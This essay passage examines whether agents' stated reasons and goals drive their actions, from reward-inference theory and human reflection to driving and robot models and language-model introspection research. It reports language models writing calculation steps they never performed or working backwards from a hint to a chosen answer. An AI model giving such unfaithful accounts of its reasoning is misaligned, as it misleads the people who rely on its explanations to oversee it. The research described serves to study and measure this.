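The competent robot always takes the action with the higher score, so it fires at blue and moves on from everything else. The perverse robot gives firing at blue the lower score, but it always takes the action with the lower score, so it does the same. The robot with no reward ignores the scores and runs Alexander's six lines. Testing them in more rooms won't tell them apart, since all three fire at the hologram and at yellow things under the lens. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists extra environments among the things that can narrow down a reward function, but using them this way requires some assumption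 about how well the person plans.

The module made such an assumption when it bet on its own quest, because it expected anything that wanted less blue to aim at the projector. A robot that wanted less blue but was very bad at dealing with projectors would have produced the same record.

The module could still reject that story as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem for people. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any planner and reward function that together produce π must contain enough information to generate π, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π alone. But the three pairs in the table are hardly any longer. To build the competent robot, a programmer takes the original program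 and adds two instructions: score 1 for whatever this program would do and 0 for anything else, then take the highest score. The perverse robot needs two more minus signs. The same two minus signs will turn any sensible account of a person into an equally simple one in which the person wants the exact opposite and is exactly wrong about how to get it. (This assumes a programming language in which such additions are short. Someone could always design a language that abbreviates the sensible account to a single character.)

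A sensible account of a human being is probably longer than these, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. An account that treats this as a bias must include its size and explain why it seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer, but they don't prove it. If they are right, the simplest account of the teacher is one in which she never makes a mistake and even loses her keys because she wants to. An assistant that tried to serve her values on this evidence alone could do badly, because whatever it did, some reward function compatible with her behaviour would make its shortfall at least half as bad as the worst possible.

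Even if the teacher plans perfectly, her gifts depend on her beliefs as well as her values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour can't determine both without further assumptions, though a researcher who assumes one can sometimes infer the other. For example, if we assume that professional tennis players want to win the game, their choice of serves reveals what they believe about their chances. If the teacher thinks that charities waste most of what they receive, she could give 1 per cent and still care greatly about the poor. She may also still be learning how to live by her values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that, in general, the behaviour of someone who is gradually learning to act well reveals only their preferred action in each situation, not how they rank the others. If the teacher has settled on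 1 per cent, an observer still can't tell whether 10 per cent would be her second choice or her last.

One might object that all this attributes rewards to things that don't have them. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until an observer flips a switch, then presses another. Flipping the switch might be like brain surgery that overrides what the machine wants, or like freeing it from tiresome social obligations that had kept it from doing what it wanted. A reader answered that their retractable pen also behaves differently after someone presses a button, and asked what the pen's preferences were. Armstrong asked in return what would make the framework applicable, since many of people's unexamined values are also swayed by random considerations. Alexander would presumably agree with the reader, at least about the blue robot.

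Looking inside an agent can sometimes settle what, if anything, it wants. In an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's, Alice has a strong poker hand, Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money, and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite aims lead to the same move, but her reasoning uses the cards in the first case and Bob's behaviour in the second. Anyone who could read her reasoning, and knew what its parts stood for, could tell which she wanted. The blue robot's code contains no scores, which favours the account with no reward, but nobody can yet read the teacher's brain in this way.

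People often agree when they judge one another's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn by observation, which the two call *normative assumptions*. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong suggests that many of these come from feelings of regret and from the stories people tell about themselves. He imagines a buyer who offers more for something after hearing a high random number. Almost everyone would call this a bias. If the buyer offers more because the seller complimented them, it is less clear that this is a mistake. If the exchange will be broadcast, Armstrong would call the higher offer perfectly rational. The buyer does the same thing each time, but people see praise and reputation, unlike random numbers, as things they care about.

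So an observer needs something like the teacher's own words to interpret her bank statements. If she is ashamed every year when she adds up her donations, her shame is some reason to count the 1 per cent as a failure rather than her considered choice. But Armstrong thinks we can't simply ask people what they value, because they lie and have biases, and any list of which answers to discount would also have to come from people.

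### Bob reconsiders

Alexander's own answer, in *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, is to ask what people would still accept after comparing their judgements. His example is Bob, who gave a homeless man ten years for stealing $1,000 and a hedge fund manager five for stealing $1,000,000. Alexander guesses that Bob imagines each crime, notices how unpleasant it feels, and names a sentence that feels about as unpleasant. If a homeless man brings images of crime to mind more easily, his sentence goes up. Bob doesn't compare the two thefts, and if he had remembered his first answer, he would have adjusted the second. Alexander thinks that when Bob sees both numbers together, he is more likely to say he must have been prejudiced, and to choose new sentences that punish the larger theft more severely, than to insist that poor thieves deserve more.

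Real people do something similar. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002) found that people who judge moral and legal cases one at a time produce a pattern they would reject if they saw it as a whole. A major reason is that they compare each case mainly with others involving the same kind of harm. One of Alexander's readers defended Bob in a similar way, arguing that a thousand dollars sounds like a lot when the thief is homeless and a million sounds like less when the thief runs a hedge fund. Another reader pictured the homeless man pointing a gun at a cashier and the manager sitting at a spreadsheet. If Bob did too, he may have been punishing violence, and his two answers need not conflict.

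In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the long equation that predicts Bob's answers is the competent robot's reward function, which assigns the highest reward to whatever Bob does. Alexander won't call the equation a preference because Bob is horrified by it. That horror is extra information that no list of Bob's sentences contains.

Alexander recommends that Bob look for a *reflective equilibrium*, where his judgements about particular cases no longer conflict with his general principles. If Bob endorses the principle that rich people shouldn't get lighter sentences more strongly than he endorses either of his original numbers, he should change the numbers. Alexander thinks a tendency that survives this process is the nearest thing to a preference, but it won't automatically motivate anyone, so Bob could reach a fair view of sentencing and still flinch at homeless men.

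Consistency is only one of the tendencies Bob has to weigh. Alexander suspects people endorse it because it is socially useful. A police chief who freed a thief because they were friends, and said he didn't much value consistency, would soon lose his job. Alexander doesn't always put consistency first himself. In a puzzle called Pascal's Mugging, a stranger threatens to do you an unimaginably large harm unless you hand over $5. The threat is almost certainly empty, but multiplying a tiny probability by a large enough harm still seems to require payment. Alexander would rather keep the money, keep the principle of multiplying probability by harm, and accept being inconsistent sometimes. One reader objected that a set of beliefs can't be right unless it is consistent. The law professor Mark Kelman, who had doubts about the research on legal judgements, also questioned how important coherence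 is, as Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge in *Is Incoherence Outrageous?*.

Bob could also make his judgements consistent in more than one way. He could reduce the homeless man's sentence to one year or raise the manager's to twenty, and either change would give the larger theft the longer sentence. His choice might depend on which case he thought about first. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the questions come in a different order. A reader of Alexander's post proposed a stricter standard, under which Bob's judgements should match those of a copy of him who met the cases in another order. If the copies disagree, there may be several equilibria and no basis in Bob for choosing between them.

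Wei Dai asked what Alexander gained by speaking of "tendencies" when other accounts of reflective equilibrium speak of intuitions or considered judgements. Dai imagined having a reflex that made him slap himself whenever he saw red. On reflection, he decided he shouldn't do this, but he couldn't get rid of the reflex. If the tendencies that remain after reflection are a person's preferences, he would seem to prefer being slapped, and Dai didn't think Alexander, who wrote *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, could accept that. Alexander answered that he'd had no particular agenda in choosing the word. To him, "intuition" implied a belief, such as that bigger thieves deserve more punishment, while "tendency" implied an action, such as saying "five years" when somebody asks.

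This reply doesn't account for the slap, which survives reflection even though the person still doesn't want to do it. The natural repair is to count a tendency only if the person endorses it, and Alexander writes of endorsement throughout the post. Endorsement would then be what separates Bob's revised sentences from the slap. Alexander's answer therefore gives a good deal of authority to the part of a person that approves and disapproves, although he began by comparing people to a robot whose thinking part controls nothing.

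### When the world isn't a grid

Reflection is also harder if people are wrong about what their values refer to. Wei Dai's grid robot has a definite goal within its model, but the real world has no coloured cells. When Dai asked what the robot actually wants, a reader of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* guessed that it wants to take whichever action leaves the fewest blue cells in its current model, and thought this rule probably didn't correspond to any coherent preference about the real world. The reader also pointed out that the robot would never agree to exchange its goal for a better one.

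Dai gave a more everyday example in *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012). A robot collects spare change around its owner's house, and its model of the world contains coins, furniture, people and pets. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The robot's values still refer to coins, but the new model doesn't represent them, so the program crashes. Dai thinks people have the same problem in a less obvious form. Our models treat pain as a simple property of a person, but physics has no such property, and nobody knows exactly which movements of particles make up pain. A selfish person gives special treatment to whatever their model labels as "self", and it is unclear what that label should cover if the person has many copies.

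LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the loss of faith in God as a clear human case. Dai regards it as a mild one, because a believer who becomes an atheist keeps the same kinds of things in their model and only reduces the number of gods to zero. He thinks people usually avoid the full problem by keeping their everyday picture of the world and using physics only where it helps them predict something. That works for eating apples, but it doesn't settle when a fetus can feel pain, the example Dai gave when a reader asked for a practical difficulty.

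Armstrong has proposed a way for a machine to extend its aim when its original description of that aim becomes inadequate. In his example, engineers have trained a version of the blue robot by rewarding it for destroying blue objects, and it works in surgery, where a blue dye marks cancer cells. The robot notices that some healthy cells are blue, some cancer cells aren't, and some dye floats loose. It also gets less reward when it blasts too hard. It infers that its reward may be a rough stand-in for destroying cancer, becomes cautious where the two aims differ, and asks its programmers which they meant. As it grows more capable, it learns to predict their answers, including their biases, and begins to check its aim against what less biased versions of them would say. Once it could easily manipulate the real programmers, it stops treating their approval as informative and stays cautious.

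As Armstrong says, none of this would happen unless engineers built in every step. One commenter doubted that the robot could ask the programmers its question, because the features it had learned might be statistical patterns with no obvious translation into words. It is also unclear how often the robot should ask. The proposal also relies on somebody having had a purpose for the robot. Its programmers can tell it that they meant cancer, but people have no designer to ask what their habits are for.

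In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong places all such cases on one continuum. It runs from whether a car painted a new colour is still a car to changes in the whole picture of the world, where it can be very unclear what to do. Most human difficulties fall between the two. If the teacher learned to care about the poor by meeting poor families at her school, she has to decide whether "the poor" includes people on another continent, and her past behaviour may not settle the question.

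### The teacher's 1 per cent

The four views of the blue robot give the teacher different advice about the gap between her words and her donations.

Alexander would tell her that she has a tendency to say generous things and a tendency to keep her money, and that neither is her one true preference. Talk of charity earns approval and costs nothing, so it is unsurprising that she talks more generously than she gives. She should do what Bob did and compare the two tendencies. If she would gladly lose her reluctance to give, but would refuse to lose her concern for the poor, then the concern is the nearest thing she has to a preference. But this test also relies mostly on talk. She can imagine giving up her reluctance without parting with any money, and she may answer differently on the day she has to sign the cheque. Reflection may also leave her content with giving 5 per cent or 20, depending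 on where she starts.

Someone who thinks of goals as real patterns, as Dennett does, would want to see what the teacher does in other circumstances. Her employer might offer to double any donation, or a pay cut might leave her with more time than money. If she gives more when the offer comes and volunteers after the pay cut, helping the poor is one of her goals, though evidently not the strongest. If she gives only when a colleague comes round with a collecting tin, a wish for approval better predicts her behaviour. On this view, her stated values matter to the extent that they help predict what she does, and anyone planning a charity's budget should rely on the 1 per cent. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here. "She cares most about her comfort" and "she cares most about the poor and is weak-willed" can predict the same donations in every circumstance, and the teacher needs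 to know which is right to decide whether to stop feeling guilty or try harder.

Some people identify a person with the part of her that reflects. On their view, her considered statement is the main evidence of what she values, and her reluctance is an obstacle, like an addict's craving when he wants to quit. She should therefore keep the reluctance from affecting what she gives, for example by having the money leave her account on payday. This view fits a module that has no connection to its laser much better than it fits her, because she controls her bank account, and Watson required a person's values to have considerable influence on what moves them. If she has given 1 per cent for twenty years, it would be reasonable to doubt that helping the poor matters to her more than anything else.

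She could also be sincere but mistaken. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024) gives familiar examples, such as a person who pursues something for a long time and then decides that it was a social script and not a value of their own. Describing it this way suggests there was a fact about the person's values all along. A commenter doubted this, since desires can keep shifting as people learn, without ever converging. If so, the teacher's considered view of her values this year is no more authoritative than the conflicting view she will hold in ten years.

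The remaining view treats the teacher's statement partly as a proposal, so the evidence for it is what she later does because she made it. A reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* made the general point that people decide what to do partly by working out what to expect of themselves, and that "I am seeking this goal" is a convenient way to work it out. The teacher should therefore say how much she will give and when, preferably to someone who will ask about it later, because a general intention tends to change what people do much less than what they intend.

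The same process can work against her. On tsvibt's hypothesis, people adopt the aims they read into their own past, and for many months the teacher gave almost nothing. If she concludes that she is not really a charitable person, she may stop giving altogether, which would make that description true, just as the charitable one might have become true. Since either description could come true, she can't choose between them on that basis. To choose, she would have to stop studying her record and ask Moran's other kind of question, about how badly the poor need the money and what else she could do with it.

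## Machines built with a separate narrator

In some machines, one part acts and another puts the action into words. Engineers can test whether the words affect what the machine does by removing them, reversing them or swapping them for nonsense, while leaving everything else unchanged. The teacher can't run a similar test on herself by deleting her thoughts about charity and seeing whether her donations change.

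### A frog with reasons

In the arcade game *Frogger*, the player steers a frog between cars and then across a river on floating logs. A program can learn the game by keeping a score for each move in each situation and always choosing the move with the highest score. If it moves left, the accurate explanation is that left had the highest score. In *Rationalization* (2017), Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues wanted to give people a more satisfying explanation. They trained a network to produce the explanation a human player might have given for the same move, and stated that this explanation need not reflect how the program had decided.

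Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, producing 225 moves, each paired with a remark. The researchers turned these into rules for generating similar remarks, so that every situation had a known right answer, and trained the network on the generated remarks. The network received the move and the board before and after it, and produced a sentence. On three maps, its sentences matched the right rule between 69 and 80 per cent of the time. Always using the most common rule would have scored about 20 per cent at best.

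The team then showed 53 people three robots making identical moves in a disguised version of the game. One robot gave rationalizations, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numerical scores. Participants most often ranked the rationalizing robot first for satisfaction and the numerical robot last, although the numerical robot's scores were the closest to how such a program chooses its moves.

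For *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues replaced the artificial remarks with more than 2,000 explanations from sixty people, who played a version of the game that paused after each move so that they could explain it aloud. One version of the new network saw only a seven-by-seven window around the frog, and another saw the whole board. In one study, 128 people rated the network's remarks alongside random remarks from the collection and remarks that three researchers had agreed were the best. The network's remarks were rated above the random ones on all four scales, including how well a remark justified the move and how much confidence it inspired, but below the best human ones. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that random remarks are easy to beat.

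Another 65 people compared the two versions of the network directly. They preferred the whole-board version by 48 to 15 for inspiring confidence, 46 to 17 for explaining a mistake, and 45 to 18 for explaining a surprising move. Its remarks were longer and seemed to look ahead. For example, its remark on one move to the right was that a central position left more time to react to cars from either side.

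The researchers had found that a score-keeping program learns to play well while seeing only a limited window of the board. A network that sees the whole board could therefore produce remarks about logs the program can't see and plans it doesn't make. One person hoped to use the explanations to learn the robot's plans in time to catch its mistakes, but the network composes each remark after the move. Another hoped to find and fix the faulty step in the robot's reasoning, but the program contains no such step. The ratings could not have revealed this problem, because the moves in these studies came from human players. People were judging how well a remark suited a move, not whether it gave a program's real reason.

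Like Alexander's module, the Frogger network has neither access nor influence. It receives only what is visible on the screen, and none of its output goes back to the player. It is even further from the controller than the module, which at least worked from its own laser's record. If two programs chose the same move on the same board for different reasons, the network would explain both moves in the same way.

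### Words that give orders

Some newer robots have a language model that sends instructions to the controller. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a pair of models built at Google DeepMind, an orchestrator and an action model. The orchestrator breaks a person's request into steps and sends each step in ordinary language to the action model, which turns it into movements of the robot's arms and grippers. The orchestrator then uses information from the scene to judge whether the step has succeeded and to choose the next instruction.

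If someone asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator can look up the weather forecast and tell the action model to pack the rain jacket. Because it chose the jacket itself, it doesn't have to guess the jacket's purpose by watching the arm. Whether a language model can correctly explain its own choices is a separate question, but the orchestrator's order certainly helped cause the movement. It still has no access to the action model's workings, so if the gripper drops the jacket, it has to work out what went wrong from the pictures, as a bystander would.

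The engineers also tried the same action model with a different orchestrator, the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The total failure rate on long tasks rose from 22 to 44.5 per cent, mainly because planning failures rose from 9 to 25.5 per cent. Unlike a narrator that only comments, an orchestrator that misunderstands a task makes the robot do the wrong thing.

The action model can also write short notes to itself before it moves the robot. In one trial, a humanoid robot was packing a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The next note was about picking the bottle up with the left hand, and the robot then did so. The note looks like a goal in the strict sense, and turning the notes on also improved the robot's progress on tasks with several steps. But in that trial, the sight of the fallen bottle could have prompted both the note and the change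 of hands, without the note causing the change.

Researchers can find out by changing the note, but not every robot has a written note to change. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) mentions a design called Fast-in-Slow, in which the slower, reasoning part passes numerical features instead of sentences to the faster, acting part.

### Changing the reason and watching the car

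Several driving models write down a reason, such as a pedestrian on the crossing, and then plan the car's path for the next few seconds. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that adding a small sideways error to the written data given to such models made their planned paths unsafe, though their reasoning stayed correct. In one scene, the text correctly mentioned a red light and the need to wait, but the plan had the car moving.

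*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether a model's words agree with its driving and whether they affect it. It tested three models in CARLA, a driving simulator. The words of one model, ORION, were compatible with its planned speed 74 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. For another, Alpamayo 1.5, the figure dropped to 13 per cent at medium range from a car blocking the lane, partly because Alpamayo tended to brake early and keep writing about slowing down when it was already crawling.

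The researchers then replaced the models' words. As a check, they first reinserted each model's own words, which did not change the path at all. On an empty road, they gave ORION a text it had once written while braking. This shortened its planned path at 82 per cent of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it at 81 per cent of steps, by 0.43 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. ORION's text affects its driving, but the meaning of the text makes little difference.

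Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its text. When the researchers inserted text about a car ahead on an empty road, it slowed down, and after 5.9 seconds it had covered 20 metres less than it otherwise would have. They also placed a simulated pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text saying that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped when it generated its own text. When a stopped car filled the lane, the same inserted text had no effect. Nguyen and colleagues expect the text to affect Alpamayo's driving less on real roads, because engineers trained it on real roads, which look different from the CARLA simulator.

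ORION's words and braking seem to be related in the way Alexander thought people's thoughts and actions are. The camera picture leads to both, so they usually match even though the meaning of the words has little effect on the braking.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran similar tests on recordings of real traffic. They altered a model's text and measured how far its planned path moved on average. From this they subtracted the shift caused by a harmless paraphrase, and they compared the result with the shift from blanking the cameras. If *d* is the average shift in metres, the relative effect of an altered text is

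(*d*<sub>altered</sub> − *d*<sub>paraphrase</sub>) / *d*<sub>blank</sub>

Of the text changes tested on Alpamayo 1.5, replacing its decision with a different one had the largest effect, about 19 per cent of the effect of blinding the car (0.64 / 3.28). For ORION and a model called AutoVLA, changing the meaning of the text had only about 3 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler had about 16 per cent.

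Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models went the way they said they would. AutoVLA did so in 187 of the 202 scenes in one set where it announced a move to the left or right. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. Alpamayo's words had more influence on its path than AutoVLA's did, but the influence was so small that the path still depended mostly on the cameras and the car's recent motion. The measure may also misjudge small manoeuvres. It records only the side on which the path ends, so a slight move to the right on a road that bends left would probably count as a contradiction.

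In another test, the researchers took an object that the model had given as its reason and erased it from the pictures. The model's new text never treated the object as still present, but its new path did not always match the new text.

None of this shows that the text is produced with access to the controller. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that agreement between text and path is necessary for an honest explanation but not sufficient, because the model may compute the path without using the text. To test for access, researchers could borrow Nisbett and Wilson's standard for people and check whether the text predicts the path better than an outsider who has seen the same pictures.

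### When the words matter

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, studied a robot-arm model called DeepThinkVLA, which writes a few sentences before each short burst of movement. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved the right way 9 per cent of the time and the wrong way 15 per cent of the time. In the other 76 per cent it didn't move noticeably. Some of those cases may be due to timing, since an arm can be on its way to a later grasp. Timing doesn't explain why the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened when the model had written that it would release something.

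The researchers then changed the text in 100 simulated tasks. The arm succeeded in 86 per cent of them with its own text, 89 per cent with corrected text, 90 per cent with gibberish, and 91 per cent both with no text and with text that named the opposite action. These differences could be due to chance. Changing the text altered many of the gripper's commands, but not in the direction the words called for.

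Yet Trinh and colleagues found that the same model's text can matter a great deal when the scene allows several tasks and the instruction is wrong. Under those conditions, correct text restored 47.8 percentage points of lost success. The two results are compatible because the arm in Karnik and colleagues' test still had a correct instruction and a clear picture, so it could do without the text. Trinh and colleagues had removed the other sources of information about which task to do.

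Similarly, in the simulated car, the text determined the car's behaviour when a pedestrian stood at the kerb, but not when another car filled the lane. Velleman gave Gilbert's story the same kind of limited influence. A narrator's influence therefore depends on the situation as well as the machine.

Some models depend on their text much more. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced a model's reasoning but left its pictures and instructions unchanged. The model's score for navigation decisions fell from 72 to 12 per cent. The average error of its planned paths rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres, so the text seems to have controlled the choice of manoeuvre more than the exact route.

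Making a model's written reasoning more accurate can also improve its driving. Karnik and colleagues added a separate model that detected likely mistakes in Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning and steered it towards more accurate text, without changing Alpamayo. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the share with a collision fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent. The same method made DeepThinkVLA's statements more accurate but left its success rate almost unchanged.

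Engineers can also build machines that tend to live up to their own stories, as Gilbert does. *Do What You Say* (2025) addresses the problem that a robot's actions may pursue a different subgoal from the one in its written plan, because its training doesn't explicitly reward a match. It proposes considering several possible movements and choosing one that carries out the plan. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), some driving models are rewarded during training when their words and actions agree. This reward could teach a model to drive as its text describes, or to describe what the car was going to do anyway. Alpamayo seems to have learned, at least partly, to follow its text. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo R1, which had not had this training, although the newer model also had more data and a stronger language model.

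### Which would pass the hologram test?

The table gives each narrator's likely result in a situation like Alexander's hologram room. These are inferences from the designs and experiments, because the researchers were testing other things.

| Narrator | Access | Influence | Hologram test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frogger network | None | None | Fails |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 orchestrator | None, but knows its own orders | Strong | Probably passes |
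| Text in ORION and AutoVLA | Not shown | Little through meaning | Probably fails |
| Text in DeepThinkVLA | Not shown | Mainly when the task is otherwise unclear | Probably fails |
| Text in Alpamayo 1.5 | Not shown | Moderate, greater when the hazard is less visible | Depends on the image |

If a Frogger program kept jumping onto a projected log and falling into the river, the network would keep generating sensible reasons for jumping onto logs. The orchestrator is much better able to correct such a mistake. Told to clear a room of blue things, it could instruct the action model to pick up the blue object, detect that the object was still there, and then instruct it to unplug the projector, provided the orchestrator could recognise the projector and the arm could pull out a plug.

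Karnik and colleagues ran something close to this test on DeepThinkVLA. In one scene, its text wrongly described the gripper as holding a box of cream cheese. When they corrected the text to say that the arm was still approaching the box, the planned movement hardly changed. Correct answers may not be enough for good planning in driving models either. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. They also compared the driving models' planned paths under such changes with reference paths. Models that answered more questions correctly did not reliably plan better paths.

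For Alpamayo 1.5, the equivalent of the hologram is a projected image of a stopped car, which the model correctly describes as an image in its text. The simulator results suggest that the car would still stop if the image filled the lane, but might drive on if it were faint and off to one side. It may be safer for the car to fail this test, because if engineers gave the text enough influence to take the car through a projected obstacle, the car would also drive into a real one whenever the text misidentified it as an image.

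## Are language models' accounts of their goals post-hoc stories?

A language model is a single network with no side module. It reads a text, produces the next word or part of a word, adds it to the text and repeats. If an engineer connects the model to other software, some of its words are commands, such as an order to delete a file. When someone asks why it gave the order, the same network writes the explanation, whereas the Frogger program needed a second network for that.

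A narrator built this way could have much better access than Alexander's module. For each word, the network computes long lists of numbers called *activations*, and it can use the activations from earlier words when it produces later ones. An explanation can therefore draw on what was happening inside the network when it wrote the command. The narrator could also influence later commands, because the explanation becomes part of the text that the network reads before writing them. But the network might explain a command just by rereading the conversation, as a bystander could, and its next command might be the same whatever explanation it gave.

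### Carrying the one

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), explains how the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One set of computations estimates the size of the answer, while another works out its exact last digit. Since 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, the two results together give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method schools teach, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

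Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such examples. If so, its explanation is a post-hoc story. Anyone who had been to school could have given the same explanation without seeing inside the network, so it also fails the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set for people. The tracing method captures only a fraction of what the network computes, and the researchers may have missed something. But the two routes they found, neither of which carries a 1, could together produce the sum.

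An explanation can also be a rationalization when the model writes it before the answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of one in its activations. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to write steps that would lead there. For an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the written steps were genuine, and the researchers could see the network computing the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. Readers could not have distinguished these cases from the text alone.

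### Reporting what training put there

The model may have misdescribed how it adds because people's writing offered a ready but wrong answer. A fairer test is to ask a model about something that no text describes. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky decisions, none of which said that the model liked risk. When they later asked one model how it tends to choose between two lotteries, it answered that it was risk-seeking. Other models, trained to write insecure code, said that their code was insecure.

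Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that a model trained to choose risky options might describe itself as risk-seeking because it looks inward, or because the same training also taught it that description. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, cites an experiment in which Wang and others taught a model the risky habit just by adding one pattern to its activations, and the model could still describe the habit. Lindsey sees this as a sign of introspection. But the pattern could push the model towards risky options and, separately, towards words about risk. The choices and the description would then agree because they share a cause, which is how Alexander explained the agreement between people's thoughts and actions.

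Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report something more exact. They used 100 characters, each choosing between two things of the same kind, such as condos for Macbeth or refrigerators for Thor. The options differed in five features, and the researchers gave each feature a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights.

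Each model then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers estimated its actual weights from those choices. They asked it in separate conversations how heavily it was weighting each feature, so it could not work out the answer by looking back at its choices, which is what Alexander's module has to do. The table shows how closely the reported weights matched the estimated ones.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
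|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Characters with no trained-in weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Characters with no trained-in weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Common sense can't explain the second row, because the original models had plenty of it and their guesses were almost useless. It may partly explain the last two rows, where the weights came from the model's own ideas about which cereal a character like Jean Valjean would buy. The correlations after training on reports approach the best that researchers have found for people.

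Plunkett and colleagues do not say whether the models were introspecting. Their prompts asked the model to imagine being Macbeth, so it might have learned Macbeth's tastes from the 50 choices, much as a reader learns about a character in a novel. If so, another model trained on the same choices could describe those tastes equally well, and the report would not require introspection.

Other researchers have tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Binder and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained to predict its own answers did so better than a second model trained on the first one's answers. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models without special training. One of its four tasks was to predict a particular word of a reply, such as the fifth, without writing the reply first. On average, models predicted themselves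 better than other models predicted them. However, Lindsey cites work by Song and colleagues, who found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves. A model is most similar to itself, so it could have this advantage without examining its own states.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues found evidence that training a model to explain itself can do more than teach it to recite what its trainers want to hear. They trained models to give explanations that fitted the behaviour of other, similar models. The explanations often fitted the trained model's own current behaviour better than the behaviour they were supposed to describe. When other training changed the model's behaviour at the same time, its explanations changed too, although nobody had corrected them. A model that was only reciting would have kept to the explanations it was given. The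 explanations followed the model's own behaviour only while those used in training stayed fairly close to what it did.

### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey's own experiments alter a model's activations and test whether its reports change to match. This tests for access to internal states more directly than checking whether a report is correct. A model can correctly describe itself as a language model because it was trained to, without using any information about its internal states.

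To find the pattern of activations for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Adding this pattern to the model's activations in a different conversation makes it tend to talk about bread. If *h* stands for the activations in one layer, *v* for the pattern and *α* for the chosen strength, the altered activations are

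*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The words in the conversation up to that point do not change, so someone reading only those words would not know that anything had happened.

In the first experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. A trial counted as a success if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it noticed something before it mentioned the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models in the study, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best, and less often at other settings. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to notice anything.

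Lindsey also injected patterns while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, to check whether the injection simply made the model more inclined to say yes. The model was no more likely to answer yes to these questions. In one failed trial, with the pattern for "ocean" injected, the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The pattern had affected the model's answer even though the model denied detecting it.

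Another experiment comes closest to testing whether a model knows what it meant to do. Lindsey asked the model which word came to mind when it read a certain sentence, but instead of letting it answer, filled in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

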